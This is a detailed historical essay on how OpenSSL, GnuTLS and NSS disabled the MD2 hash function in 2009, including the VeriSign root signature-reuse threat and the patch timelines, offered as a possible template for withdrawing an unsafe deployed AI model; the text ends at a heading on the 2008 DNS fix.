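# The 2009 disabling of the MD2 hash function as a template for withdrawing an unsafe AI model

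## What was wrong with MD2, and why compare it with an unsafe AI model?

MD2 is a hash function, an algorithm that turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value that serves as the data's fingerprint. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed it in 1989. For some years it helped to secure websites, because companies used it when signing the certificates that vouch for a website's identity. In 2009 the developers of several widely used security libraries, including OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, stopped accepting certificates signed using MD2. These projects had no common owner, and the weakness that worried them still required too much computation for anyone to exploit.

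The episode may be useful outside cryptography. Many companies now build products on the same few AI models, and if one of those models turns out to be unsafe, someone has to get every company using it to stop. Whether MD2 offers a template for that depends a good deal on the technical details, especially why the most obvious repairs would have failed.

### A visit to a secure website

When a customer bought a book on Amazon's website in 2009, the browser had to encrypt the card number so that only Amazon could read it. To do this, it needed Amazon's public key, which is one of a pair of linked numbers. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Encryption alone was not enough to protect the customer, though, because anyone can generate a pair of keys. If an attacker diverted the customer to a copy of the site, the browser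 would encrypt the card number with the attacker's key, and the attacker could read it.

Certificates exist to close this gap. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party, such as a website. A company called a certificate authority checks who controls the site, then signs the certificate. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009), the paper that set out the MD2 flaw, described VeriSign as probably the best known of these authorities, which by some counts numbered more than 200.

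The authority adds a digital signature to the certificate. This is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The authority computes a hash of the certificate's text and signs the hash instead of the full text. This is safe as long as each hash corresponds, for practical purposes, to only one text. MD2 was disabled because that assumption was becoming unreliable.

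To check the authority's signature, the browser needs the authority's public key, which comes in its own certificate, and another authority may have signed that one. Certificates between the website's and the top of the chain are called intermediate certificates, and their holders can sign further certificates. The certificate at the top is called the root certificate. Software trusts a root because the manufacturer installed it with the software, and trust in all the certificates below derives from it. No higher authority exists to sign a root, so the authority that issues it signs it with its own key. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) write in *MD5 considered harmful today* that such a certificate "has to be trusted for its own sake".

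Developers of browsers and mail programs often leave this checking to a library, which is code that many programs share. Firefox used NSS. Many less visible programs used OpenSSL. Kaminsky and colleagues found calls to it in the download tool Wget, the backup system Bacula and the directory software OpenLDAP, among others. The rules in a few libraries therefore determine which signatures a large number of programs accept.

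### Collisions and preimages

MD2 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a 128-bit value that begins, in hexadecimal, with 03d85a0d. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a value that begins with 6b890c92. The two values have no visible relation, as is expected of a hash function.

A hash function's output has a fixed length and its input may have any length, so different inputs with the same hash must exist. The function is fit for signatures only while nobody can find them. Sotirov and colleagues give the standard definitions. For a hash function H, a collision is a pair of different inputs m and m′ such that H(m) = H(m′), and the attacker is free to choose both. A preimage attack starts from a given hash h and finds an input m such that H(m) = h. A second preimage is a different input with the same hash as one the attacker already has, and a working preimage attack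 can find one.

Collisions are much easier to find than preimages. For a hash of k bits, trying inputs at random takes about 2^k attempts to find one that hashes to a given value (a preimage), but only about 2^(k/2) to find any two that share a hash (a collision). For the same reason, a room of 23 people probably contains two who share a birthday, but probably nobody born on a date named in advance. MD2 produces 128-bit hashes, so this method takes about 2^128 attempts to find a preimage and 2^64 (about 18 quintillion) to find a collision.

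The two also differ in how much help a forger needs. In December 2008 Sotirov and colleagues demonstrated a collision attack on MD5, a younger relative of MD2. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one a harmless certificate for a website and the other an intermediate certificate that could sign for any site. They had a commercial authority sign the harmless one, then copied the signature onto the other, which all common browsers accepted. But the attack needed an authority that still signed with MD5 and used predictable serial numbers and dates. Few such authorities were left, and when they moved to SHA-1, a newer hash function, the immediate danger was largely over.

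A second-preimage attack doesn't require an authority to sign anything new. The attacker picks an existing signature on a document they had no part in creating, then looks for another document for which that signature is also valid. In *MD2 to Historic Status*, the Internet Engineering Task Force notice that retired the function, Turner and Chen (2011) call this "even more severe" for digital signatures than a collision and conclude that nobody should use MD2 for them.

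MD2 was weak in this respect. Rivest designed it for 8-bit machines. The algorithm cuts the padded message into 16-byte blocks, appends a 16-byte checksum as the last block and puts every block through 18 rounds of mixing with a fixed table of 256 values. Without the checksum, an attacker can find a collision in about 2^12 operations. Turner and Chen report that the best collision attack on MD2 with the checksum takes 2^63.3 operations, which is hardly better than guessing.

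In 2004 Frédéric Muller reduced the work needed for a preimage attack on MD2 from 2^128 operations to about 2^104. Later research brought this down to 2^97. *An improved preimage attack on MD2* (Thomsen, 2008) then lowered it to about 2^73, a further reduction by a factor of about 17 million.

### How a forger could reuse VeriSign's signature

Kaminsky and colleagues raise the objection that MD2's weakness might not matter, since authorities had stopped signing with it years before. They answer by pointing to a single old signature.

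VeriSign's main root certificate, the "Class 3 Public Primary Certification Authority", dates from 29 January 1996 and was due to expire on 1 August 2028. VeriSign had signed it with the root's own key, as authorities do with roots, using MD2 for the hash. The company was still using MD2 in March 1998, possibly because its signing hardware could not produce newer hashes. By all accounts, it had since used the root's key only on SHA-1 hashes.

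The old signature on a root certificate plays no part in whether software trusts that root. When Wilson (2009), in *Roots that are identical except for signature algorithm and serial number*, asked Mozilla's developers in May 2009 whether to keep such roots, Nelson Bolyard replied that their software generally did not check the signatures on trusted roots at all, and called those signatures "simply irrelevant". But everyone with a browser has a copy of the old signature, and the attack uses it.

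1. The attacker takes the VeriSign root from any browser, computes its MD2 hash and notes VeriSign's signature on that hash.
2. The attacker drafts an intermediate certificate that names VeriSign as its issuer and contains a public key whose private half the attacker holds.
3. The attacker searches for a version of this draft whose MD2 hash equals that of the root. This is the second preimage, and practically the whole cost of the attack lies here.
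4. The attacker copies the signature from the root onto the draft. VeriSign signed only the hash, and the hash is the same, so the signature is valid for the draft as well.
5. With the forged intermediate the attacker signs a certificate for a bank or a shop and diverts customers to a copy of its site. The browser follows the chain up to the VeriSign root, finds every signature in order and shows the padlock.

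The attack doesn't involve VeriSign's servers, so the company would have had nothing to notice. Victims would have had little chance of detecting it either. Jeff Moss, who founded the Black Hat security conference, where Kaminsky presented the flaw in July 2009, told reporters that "you can't go back forensically" and find out whether somebody had used it (InternetNews, *Kaminsky Warns of SSL Vulnerabilities*, 2009).

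A forger could also start from a signature other than the one on the root certificate. Kaminsky and colleagues scanned the Internet and found a certificate that Thawte, another authority owned by VeriSign, had signed with MD2 in 2001 (later than their own account of MD2's disuse suggests). A forger could use this signature even though the certificate had expired in 2002, belonged to an ordinary website, and matched a private key that someone else held. The forger writes a new name, key and expiry date, and only has to keep the hash the same.

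### How far off the attack was

In 2009 nobody could carry out the third step. Kaminsky and colleagues called the attack "slightly out of computational reach" because it needed 2^73 operations, 512 times as many as the 2^64 that people had already completed in earlier computations.

They name no such computation, but distributed.net, a network of volunteers who lent out their computers' idle time, ran a public one. It found a 64-bit encryption key on 14 July 2002 after 1,757 days, according to its page *Project RC5*. The volunteers had tried 15.8 quintillion keys, about 85 per cent of 2^64. eWeek's *Distributed.Net Team Deciphers Message Encrypted in RC5-64* equated their processing power to that of nearly 46,000 PCs with 2 GHz processors. If we roughly assume that testing a key takes about as much work as one MD2 operation, 2^73 operations at the same pace would have taken close to three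 thousand years.

Whether a factor of 512 is comforting or alarming depends on how fast one expects computers and mathematics to improve. Kaminsky speculated that the computing power would exist within two years. The paper put more weight on the mathematics, arguing that after the fall from 2^97 to 2^73, one more advance of that sort would bring the attack within range of a large distributed effort.

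The two-year estimate may have been too short. The factor of 512 counts only operations, but Thomsen's attack also needs memory for about 2^73 message blocks, or about 150 billion terabytes at 16 bytes a block. A key search like distributed.net's needs almost no memory, so the comparison makes the attack look easier than it was. In March 2011, near the end of Kaminsky's two years, 2^73 was still the best figure Turner and Chen could cite in their notice. NIST's *CVE-2009-2409*, the entry in the US government's public register of software flaws, also describes the scope of the problem as limited because the amount of computation was still large.

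MD2 was therefore judged unsafe before anyone had exploited it, on the basis of published mathematics and a guess about hardware. Moss told reporters it was one of the few times when "we can see the attack coming" and react in advance. Turner and Chen later stated this as a general principle: "Algorithms need to be withdrawn before a catastrophic break is discovered." They reasoned that cryptography takes years to deploy and years to withdraw. MD2 also had to be withdrawn early because an attack that runs offline and leaves no trace gives no clear signal to wait for.

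### Why deleting or re-signing the root would not have worked

Deleting the root from browsers would have stopped the forgery if it also removed VeriSign's key. But it would also have broken a large part of the secure web, because many genuine certificates, including Amazon's, depended on this root. Mozilla's *Add SHA1 version of Verisign's PCA1-G1, PCA2-G1, and PCA3-G1 roots*, the public record of a request VeriSign made in 2009, shows the damage on a small scale. Kathleen Wilson, who handled the request for Mozilla, removed the MD2 root from a browser and then could not connect to Hewlett-Packard's website.

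VeriSign asked Mozilla to keep the old root for a related reason. It had issued intermediate certificates that identified their issuer by the old root's serial number, and some versions of Firefox would look only for that number. Customers would have to replace their certificates first, which VeriSign expected "might take several years". Mozilla's developers replied that recent versions of Firefox no longer had the problem. VeriSign also asked Mozilla to keep one of its lesser roots, saying customers needed it to read ten years or more of archived mail.

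The gentler option was to sign the root again with SHA-1, and VeriSign was already doing so. The replacement root had the same name and public key as the old one, but a new serial number and an expiry date one day later. Tim Callan, a marketing executive at VeriSign, told InternetNews that the company had completed its move from MD2 to SHA-1 on 17 May.

However, a new signature on the root does not stop this attack. A browser checks an intermediate certificate's signature against the issuer's public key, and that key had not changed, so the MD2 signature from 1996 still matches it whichever version of the root the browser holds. Deleting the MD2 version after installing the SHA-1 version would therefore not have prevented the attack. VeriSign could not take the signature back either, because practically every computer with a browser had a copy.

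A root with a new key would have solved the problem if software had also stopped trusting the old key, but every certificate beneath the old root would then have needed a replacement. Google did eventually stop trusting the old root, for an unrelated reason. Sleevi (2015), in *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*, announced that Chrome, Android and Google's other products would distrust both the MD2 and the SHA-1 version of the root, because Symantec, which by then operated it, had given notice that it would no longer run it by the industry's common rules. Symantec did not expect its customers to notice the removal, whereas the same step in 2009 would have cut off some of the largest sites on the web.

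The remaining option was to change how software checks certificates. Kaminsky and colleagues considered having it reject any chain in which the same hash occurs twice. This would catch a forgery made from the root, because the root and the forgery would both be in the chain. But it would be somewhat complicated to implement, and it would miss a forgery made from the Thawte certificate, because the original would not be in the chain. They preferred a rule suggested by an unnamed affected party. Software would accept MD2 on root certificates, where the signature is irrelevant, and refuse it everywhere else. They could find no flaw in this rule, and it would do little harm to legitimate websites, since they knew of no authority that still issued MD2 certificates.

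VeriSign had stopped using MD2, but it could not make a customer's browser reject an MD2 signature it had already issued. Only the software on the customer's computer could do that, so the job fell to the people who wrote the cryptographic libraries. In their summary of who had to act, Kaminsky and colleagues assigned the change of validation rules to these library makers and asked the certificate authorities to agree to the plan. They listed browser makers only as "possibly" needing to act.

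### The same question for an AI model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which other companies build products. Its provider is the company that develops and releases it. A deployer is a company that builds or runs a product on a provider's model, such as a bank whose customer-service assistant passes every question to it. Some foundation models are hosted, which means they run on the servers of the provider or a cloud company and deployers reach them over the network. Others are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with a copy can run on their own machines. A provider can shut down a hosted model on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies of an open-weight model that are already out, just as VeriSign could not recall copies of its 1996 signature.

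Suppose researchers find a serious fault in a foundation model after hundreds of deployers have built on it. It is too late to withhold the model, so the remaining option is withdrawal, which means ending the use of a model that is already deployed. For MD2, a handful of library developers could do most of this by changing a rule in their code. They did so before there was a known victim, and a substitute was already in general use. An AI model has no obvious equivalent of those libraries between it and all the products that depend on it. Can anyone still get many independent companies to stop using one model?

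## Did the libraries disable MD2 in one coordinated update?

No, the three projects changed their code separately, and their first working releases came out over more than a year: GnuTLS in January 2009, NSS in April 2009 and OpenSSL in February 2010. They did share information in the summer of 2009. Maintainers of the affected software learned of Kaminsky's talk in advance and kept it private under an embargo, an agreed period of silence, while they prepared fixes. They also used the same CVE identifier, a public reference number for a flaw that all affected vendors use.

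The episode may look like a single update because the official description of that number, CVE-2009-2409, covers all three libraries in one sentence. *CVE-2009-2409 deprecate MD2 in SSL cert validation (Kaminsky)* (Cox, 2009) gives a much fuller account. Mark Cox, who worked on security at Red Hat, opened this entry in the company's bug database three weeks before the talk. Red Hat builds a Linux system out of software from many independent projects and supplies the updates for it. The projects' own release notes and mailing lists confirm most of his account and correct it in a few places.

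### GnuTLS: a rule that had no effect

GnuTLS tried to get rid of MD2 long before the other libraries. Simon Josefsson, one of its maintainers, expressed doubts in *Certificate verification failed* (2005) about supporting MD2, "and even MD5", by default. Less than two weeks later, on 7 November 2005, the project announced that GnuTLS would refuse certificates signed with either function unless a programmer set a flag to allow them. Josefsson recalled in 2009 that some people had opposed the decision at the time.

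The refusal did not work. At the end of December 2008, just after Sotirov and colleagues had shown their forged MD5 certificate, a developer named Daniel Kahn Gillmor took the old announcement to mean that GnuTLS users had been safe for three years. Gillmor (2008), in *deprecating MD5 in signature verification for gnutls-{cli,serv}*, then reported that the library's own command-line program connected to a site with an MD5-signed certificate and gave no warning. Gillmor tested only two recent versions, so it is unclear how long the rule had been failing.

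A small fault caused GnuTLS to accept certificates signed with MD2 or MD5 even though it had detected the weak signatures. One function examined each certificate's signature and, when it found either hash, correctly marked the certificate as insecure and invalid in a variable. It also returned a number to the function that had called it. The calling function checked the variable only if that number was 0, but the first function never returned 0 in this case.

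Gillmor traced this with a debugger and proposed adding the line "ret = 0" in two places, one for certificates and one for the lists of revoked certificates that authorities publish. Mavrogiannopoulos (2009), another maintainer, replied in the same thread on 6 January: "Looks like the correct thing to do. Apply it!" According to GnuTLS's release notes, the fix came out in the development version 2.7.4 on 7 January and in the stable version 2.6.4 on 6 February. It also came out for an older line on 6 February, as version 2.4.3, although Josefsson had written a month earlier that he had resources to make releases for only the two newest lines.

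GnuTLS had a different MD2 problem a few weeks earlier, which shows what a careless ban would have done. In November 2008 the developers fixed an unrelated flaw that let attackers pose as any website. The fix changed how the library checked a chain of certificates, so that it also checked the signature on the root. On 3 December a Debian user, Michael Kiefer, complained that the finance program KMyMoney could no longer connect to his bank. The bank's chain ended in a root signed with MD2, and Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos had removed the MD2 code from GnuTLS, mistakenly believing that libgcrypt, the library underneath it, provided its own.

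Mavrogiannopoulos and Josefsson were trying to restore one customer's access to a bank account. Mavrogiannopoulos offered to put the MD2 code back. Josefsson (2008), in *Bug#507633*, thought MD2 should not be needed, since the chain's only MD2 signature was the root's own, which does not need checking. If MD2 appeared anywhere else in the chain, Josefsson wrote, verification "should definitely fail". Kaminsky and colleagues recommended essentially the same rule the following summer.

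The fix took several attempts. Josefsson's first patch passed the new tests but changed the behaviour of a public function. Within hours he withdrew it in favour of Mavrogiannopoulos's approach, which ignored a self-signed certificate at the end of a chain. This left a problem for users who relied directly on an MD2-signed root. Josefsson proposed to leave that as a documented bug, since few such roots existed, and added, "One might see that as a feature, even." Versions 2.7.3 (10 December) and 2.6.3 (12 December) included the fix. Cox's notes list it under version 2.6.1, but that came out on 10 November, before Kiefer's complaint.

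Once GnuTLS's refusal of weak signatures began to work, it caused some connections to fail. In *Stricter GnuTLS rejects outmoded X.509 certs*, Gillmor mentioned several reports of failed connections to mail servers and LDAP directories, which organisations use to look up their staff and accounts. Another Debian user found that GnuTLS rejected a recently issued certificate from CAcert, a volunteer-run authority. Josefsson (2009), in *Bug#513922*, explained that CAcert's intermediate certificate had an MD5 signature, and changed the error message to give the reason. Gillmor blamed these failures on MD5 signatures and an outdated certificate format. The ban on MD2 itself seems to have caused little trouble once the library stopped checking roots.

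### NSS: off by default, with a way back

The forged MD5 certificate also set off the change in NSS. On the day the researchers published it, Nelson Bolyard proposed in *Stop honoring digital signatures in certificates and CRLs based on weak hashes* that NSS should at least have an option to refuse MD5 signatures. A commenter asked about MD2, which was "still used, surprisingly". Bolyard added it to the list of suggestions, remarking that it would be easy enough. Someone else wondered what would happen to roots signed with MD2, but NSS already ignored those signatures, so it avoided the problem that had cut off Kiefer's bank.

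The developers then argued for weeks about the default. Bolyard's first design left every hash function enabled and let each program turn off individual functions. Wan-Teh Chang objected that every program using NSS would then need new code to become any safer, and asked for a library that was "secure by default". Bolyard replied that the sponsors of NSS development were split. Some wanted security first, even if that broke existing products, while others would not accept any update that forced them to modify, or even recompile, a working program.

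The NSS developers disabled MD2 by default but let administrators and programmers turn it back on. Administrators could do this without rebuilding the program by setting an environment variable, NSS_ALLOW_WEAK_SIGNATURE_ALG, which the program read when it started. A reviewer wanted the variable to expire after some months and proposed a longer name, beginning NSS_MAKE_VULNERABLE_TO_MD2_ATTACK and ending OR_YOU_WILL_BE_SORRY. The developers kept the milder name and set no expiry date.

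The variable originally covered MD4 as well, until the developers noticed that NSS had never implemented MD4. In practice, it only re-enabled MD2. A second variable let administrators switch individual hash functions on or off. Julien Pierre, in *add environment variable to disable/enable hash algorithms in cert/CRL signatures*, suggested it partly for customers who wanted to refuse MD5 before the rest of the web was ready. MD5 stayed on because too many websites still depended on it.

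NSS 3.12.3 came out in April 2009 with these changes, and Firefox 3.5 used it. Nobody in the discussion mentioned Kaminsky or reusing the signature on VeriSign's root. One reviewer admitted they hadn't had time to find out "just how broken MD2 is". Dropping MD2 took little extra work while the developers were dealing with MD5, and that seems to have been enough reason to do it.

### OpenSSL: two steps in a fixed order

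OpenSSL disabled MD2 in two steps, in June and July 2009. The order of the steps mattered because of how the library finds its hash functions.

When a program starts using OpenSSL, the library fills a table with the hash functions it supports. Each certificate names the hash function used in its signature. OpenSSL looks up that name in the table, and if it finds no entry, it cannot check the signature and rejects the certificate. OpenSSL's July change, *Remove MD2 from digest algorithm table*, deleted six lines of code, three in each of two files, and added none. This made certificates signed with MD2 fail without any special rule against them.

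But until June, OpenSSL also checked the signature on a trusted root. If the developers had emptied MD2's table entry first, OpenSSL would have been unable to verify the signature on the VeriSign root at the top of Amazon's chain, and would have rejected Amazon's genuine certificate along with any forgery. The same problem had shut Kiefer out in December, when GnuTLS checked the root's signature but no longer had its MD2 code.

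In June the developers made OpenSSL stop verifying the signatures on self-signed certificates by default. According to the changelog that Gentoo (2010) reproduced, checking them "just wastes time without adding any security", and a programmer could restore the check with a flag. After this change, removing MD2 affected only the certificates below the root, where a forger would need MD2 to be accepted.

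The July change left the MD2 code in the 0.9.8 series. Removing it could have broken existing programs that called MD2 directly for purposes other than certificates. The developers had more freedom to make incompatible changes in the new 1.0 series. There, Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, also left MD2 out of the standard build in *Delete MD2 from algorithm tables as in 0.9.8-stable*. Anyone compiling the library could still put the function back. On 21 August 2009, the maintainers of Fedora, Red Hat's community version of Linux, added the option "enable-md2" to their package of a 1.0.0 test version (Red Hat's *rpms/openssl/devel openssl.spec*, 2009). This made the function available to programs again but did not return MD2 to the table that certificate checks relied on.

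Vourgère (2010), in *Bug#574178*, found that after the removal, OpenSSL's command-line tool for computing hashes still accepted the command "openssl md2" but printed the MD5 hash of the input. A user who relied on it would have got a wrong answer with no warning. The equivalent command "openssl dgst -md2" stopped with an error, but then printed a help text that still listed MD2 as an option (Debian's *Bug#574183*).

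### Which OpenSSL release first carried the fix?

On 8 July Cox wrote that no official OpenSSL release contained the two changes yet, and that they would appear in version 1.0.0 and in whichever version followed 0.9.8k. The next version was 0.9.8l, so one would expect it to contain the fix. The description of CVE-2009-2409 also suggests this, because it lists only versions up to 0.9.8k as affected.

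The developers of Gentoo, another Linux system, also seem to have expected 0.9.8l to contain the MD2 fix. In the Gentoo record *Disable MD2 to prevent certificate spoofing* (Buchholz, 2009), a developer reported on 5 November that 0.9.8l was available to Gentoo users. More than two weeks later, the same developer noted that the release did not contain the fix and added it to Gentoo's own package, 0.9.8l-r1. The record's title lists 0.9.8l-r2 as the first safe package. The "r" in both numbers marks a revision by Gentoo, so the fix was Gentoo's addition to the official code.

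The first stable official release of OpenSSL to remove MD2 was 0.9.8m, which came out on 25 February 2010, nearly seven months after the embargo ended. The project's summary of changes lists the removal under that version (OpenSSL). Its only item for 0.9.8l is a temporary workaround for a different flaw, so 0.9.8l was still vulnerable. Version 1.0.0 came later, on 29 March 2010, according to OpenSSL's *NEWS*.

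Many users had the fix before then, because the organisations that distribute Linux took the changes from OpenSSL's code repository and applied them to the versions they already shipped. *nspr, nss:weak hash signatures* (2009), a list of security alerts on the Linux news site LWN, includes OpenSSL updates from Ubuntu on 14 September, Debian on 15 September and Mandriva on 21 September.

### What the embargo covered

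In the 8 July entry, Cox described the attack, listed what each library had done and wrote that "most vendors" had chosen to disable MD2 completely for certificate checks. Cox wrote about OpenSSL's changes as one of its developers ("we have disabled MD2 support"), so Red Hat had direct contact with at least one of the projects. Cox saw "no immediate panic" and did not ask anyone to hurry.

By that day all three projects had already changed their code in public, although the embargo had kept the attack on VeriSign's root secret. GnuTLS had released its fix six months earlier. The NSS developers had argued about theirs in an open bug report, where ordinary users joined in. OpenSSL's developers had put both changes into a public repository, and explained the second by saying that several standards advised against MD2 in new applications.

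Probably only OpenSSL acted because of Kaminsky's warning. It made its two changes in the weeks before the talk, and Kaminsky was in touch with the project, since the changelog for 0.9.8m credits him with reporting another certificate-handling fault. The changelog does not credit him with the MD2 change, so the connection is an inference. GnuTLS and NSS had other reasons and had finished before the embargo became relevant to them.

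Kaminsky gave the talk at Black Hat on 29 July. The next morning Cox noted that the issue was now public and lifted the embargo on Red Hat's entry. The US government's vulnerability database published the identifier the same day, with Red Hat as its source (NVD's *CVE-2009-2409 Detail*).

| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2005 | GnuTLS announces that it will refuse MD2 and MD5 signatures | Gillmor |
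| 10 and 12 December 2008 | GnuTLS 2.7.3 and 2.6.3 repair chains that end in an MD2-signed root | GnuTLS |
| 7 January 2009 | GnuTLS 2.7.4 is the first release with the repaired refusal of MD2 | GnuTLS |
| 6 February 2009 | GnuTLS 2.6.4 brings the repair to the stable line | GnuTLS |
| April 2009 | NSS 3.12.3 disables MD2 by default | Cox |
| June 2009 | OpenSSL's developers stop checking a root's own signature | Cox |
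| Early July 2009 | OpenSSL's developers remove MD2 from the algorithm tables | Cox |
| 8 July 2009 | Cox opens Red Hat's entry under embargo | Cox |
| 20 July 2009 | Red Hat ships the new NSS for Enterprise Linux 5 | Cox |
| 29 July 2009 | Kaminsky presents the flaw at Black Hat | Cox |
| 30 July 2009 | The embargo ends and CVE-2009-2409 becomes public; Red Hat ships NSS security updates for Enterprise Linux 4 and 5 | Cox, NVD |
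| 9 to 16 November 2009 | Red Hat ships three Java updates | Cox |
| 20 January 2010 | Red Hat ships OpenSSL for Enterprise Linux 5 | Cox |
| 25 February 2010 | OpenSSL 0.9.8m is the first stable official release with both changes | OpenSSL |
| 25 March 2010 | Red Hat ships OpenSSL for Enterprise Linux 3 and 4, and GnuTLS for Enterprise Linux 5 | Cox |

### How long the fixes took to reach Red Hat's customers

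A library's maintainers can change their code in an afternoon, but most people get the library from a distributor, and their copies keep accepting MD2 until the distributor sends an update. Red Hat's customers received these updates over eight months.

NSS came first, on 20 July, when Red Hat moved Enterprise Linux 5 to a newer version of it. The embargo was still in force, and the update was meant to fix other problems. Firefox on that system used the shared copy of NSS, so the update also made the browser and related programs refuse MD2. After the embargo ended, Red Hat issued NSS security updates for Enterprise Linux 4 and 5 on 30 July, and for two older maintained versions on 31 July and 12 August. It labelled them "Critical", presumably because of other flaws fixed in the same updates, since Cox had been so relaxed about MD2. An update for SeaMonkey, a browser suite in Enterprise Linux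 3, followed on 9 September.

Java needed its own updates. Red Hat shipped them on 9, 10 and 16 November for three versions of Java, and on 11 December for the copy inside its Network Satellite Server, a product for managing many machines.

Red Hat did not disable MD2 in OpenSSL until 20 January 2010 on Enterprise Linux 5 and 25 March on Enterprise Linux 3 and 4. For NSS, Red Hat had adopted a finished release that contained the fix. OpenSSL had no such release in January, so Red Hat had to backport the fix, which means adapting it from a newer version of a program to an older version that is still supported. For some months, then, Firefox on a fully updated Enterprise Linux 5 machine would have refused a forged MD2 certificate that a program relying on OpenSSL could still have accepted.

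Red Hat patched GnuTLS last, on 25 March 2010. That was 442 days after the first working GnuTLS fix and 238 days after the embargo ended. The delay is striking because the release notes for that first fix credit Tomas Mraz, who wrote from a Red Hat address, with helping to debug it. Cox had foreseen that an older version of GnuTLS would need several patches, because the original code for refusing weak signatures was faulty. GnuTLS had also introduced its bans on MD2 and MD5 together, and Red Hat had to separate them because refusing MD5 would have broken connections that customers still used. Cox's entry does not explain why this took eight months, but Red Hat rated the GnuTLS update only "Moderate".

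Other distributors updated the same libraries on different schedules. Ubuntu had updated all three by mid-September 2009. Debian released its NSS update in August, OpenSSL in September and GnuTLS in November. Gentoo, whose developers had spotted the gap in OpenSSL 0.9.8l, declared the fixed NSS stable only on 6 November, about seven months after that version's release (Buchholz (2009), in *Disable MD2 digest algorithm*). Mandriva issued a Java update for the flaw on 28 April 2010, and the government database's references extend to announcements about the logging program syslog-ng in January 2011. Red Hat closed its entry on 10 June 2016.

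## Why did independent projects act when nobody could compel them?

Independent projects refused MD2 mainly because doing so caused them almost no trouble. The developers of OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS had no common regulator and few legal obligations to their users. The licence in OpenSSL's MD2 files, which Android's *Removing MD2* reproduces, disclaimed liability for any damage the code might cause. The developers did have to worry about breaking their users' connections, but few connections still depended on MD2.

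Such an explanation is easy to give afterwards. It is more convincing if it also explains why developers left MD5 enabled for years, why many vendors fixed a flaw in the Internet's address system on one day in 2008, and why SHA-1 was retired slowly.

### What made MD2 cheap to refuse

Any maintainer could check the case against MD2 without trusting VeriSign or Kaminsky. Thomsen had published the attack, every browser contained the VeriSign root, and Kaminsky and colleagues printed the one-line OpenSSL command that displays the root's MD2 signature. But careful checking probably persuaded few people. One NSS reviewer admitted not knowing how broken MD2 was, and the project disabled it anyway. The public evidence probably mattered more because it left nobody with a good reason to defend MD2.

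Few people wanted to defend MD2. Cox noted that not many valid MD2 certificates remained and that the main one was a root. Specifications had also discouraged MD2 for years. According to Turner and Chen, the 1998 version of PKCS #1, a standard for RSA signatures, limited MD2 to backward compatibility, and version 1.1 of TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, dropped it. But Hayes, in *Black Hat 2009 Session*, quoted VeriSign's Tim Callan as saying that many companies had built MD2 checking into their applications, so closing the hole might take months. All three library projects had already changed their code when he said this.

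SHA-1 was already in general use as a replacement and was faster than MD2. Website owners had switched to another hash function long before the libraries stopped accepting MD2, so they did not have to buy or install anything.

The code changes were small, and GnuTLS and NSS both offered a way to turn MD2 back on. This may have been decisive for NSS, where some sponsors strongly objected to changing working programs. OpenSSL's developers disabled MD2 without an equivalent setting for certificate checks, so the option to reverse the change was helpful but not essential.

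Finally, the developers of each library could disable MD2 without waiting for the others. Usually, when one program refuses something that its rivals accept, users see a website fail only in that program and blame the program, but MD2 was so rare that this hardly happened.

### How distributors and defaults spread the change

Firefox on Red Hat's system used the shared copy of NSS, so Cox expected that removing MD2 from that copy would "cascade into Firefox and related applications". Users only had to install Red Hat's updates, and the developers of those programs didn't have to agree to the change or even know about it.

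The default setting mattered for the same reason. After the change, systems that had accepted MD2 by default refused it unless an administrator found the setting and chose to re-enable MD2.

Distributors could also omit or reverse a change. Red Hat left the refusal of MD5 out of its GnuTLS update, and Fedora's maintainers put the MD2 function back into their OpenSSL package. Käsper (2015), in *Removing obsolete crypto from OpenSSL 1.1*, complained that when OpenSSL's developers disable an algorithm, they are "just pushing the decision on the distros". So the three projects could not decide alone whether an algorithm stayed available, but they and a handful of distributors could decide it for a very large number of programs.

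### MD5 was more dangerous, but stayed enabled

Developers disabled MD2 before MD5 even though MD5 was more dangerous, so danger did not decide the order. Researchers had found MD5 weak in the mid-1990s and broken it in 2004. Stevens (2009) reports that some certificate authorities kept using it, either because they thought a real attack was too difficult or because they did not know of the danger. In December 2008, Sotirov and colleagues used MD5 to forge a certificate that browsers accepted, which nobody could yet do with MD2.

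But many websites still depended on MD5. Netcraft's *Governments and banks still using weak MD5-signed SSL certificates* put its share at 14 per cent of all website certificates that month. In Chromium's *MD5 Certificate Statistics* (2009), two engineers reported how often people encountered MD5 while browsing, based on data from volunteers who ran test versions of Chrome. MD5 certificates appeared in 2.23 per cent of secure connections and 6.1 per cent of browsing sessions, so a sudden ban would have disrupted about one session in sixteen. The engineers suggested refusing MD5 only on intermediate certificates, which would have affected just 58 of 542,846 sessions and made an attack much harder.

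Mozilla set a deadline for rejecting certificates signed with MD5. Wilson, in *By default, stop accepting MD5 as a hash algorithm in certificate signatures*, asked for the change to appear in the first Firefox release on or after 30 June 2011. Smith, in *Stop accepting MD5 as a hash algorithm in signatures*, estimated from a survey of the web that about 8,400 MD5-signed certificates would still be valid after that date, nearly all of them from one Equifax root. Smith wanted someone to warn the root's owner that thousands of customers' websites were about to stop working. A colleague replied that the companies responsible had heard about the deadline many times.

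Firefox still accepted MD5 after the deadline passed. NSS developers worried that some corporate networks relied on hardware that used it, and they wanted a hidden setting for those customers. The patch that turned MD5 off in Firefox was 801 bytes long and changed one setting from true to false. Mozilla's developers added it while preparing Firefox 14, took it out to write a clearer error message and warn businesses, and released it in Firefox 16. In August 2012, more than a year after the deadline, Netcraft still found 1,300 websites with MD5 certificates, and the then-current version of Firefox opened them without a warning.

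One person who tried the early version predicted that when a user complained to a website about the error, the staff would answer that the site "works for everyone else, even IE users" and conclude that the user's own computer was at fault. The developers who disabled MD2 had avoided this disadvantage of going first.

Apple and Google had already removed MD5, Apple from its phones with iOS 5 in 2011 and Google from Chrome that December. Google (2014) recalled that the change caught out a number of companies, schools and small businesses whose proxy software still used MD5. Such software decrypts users' web traffic to inspect it, then presents the browser with its own certificate. A scan of public websites would not have found these certificates, so counts like Netcraft's understated how many people depended on MD5.

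MD5 is an imperfect comparison, however, because certificate authorities could remove most of the danger by no longer signing with it, which would not have helped with MD2. Browser makers therefore had less reason to hurry with MD5, and they also had more to lose by disabling it.

### The DNS fix of July 2008

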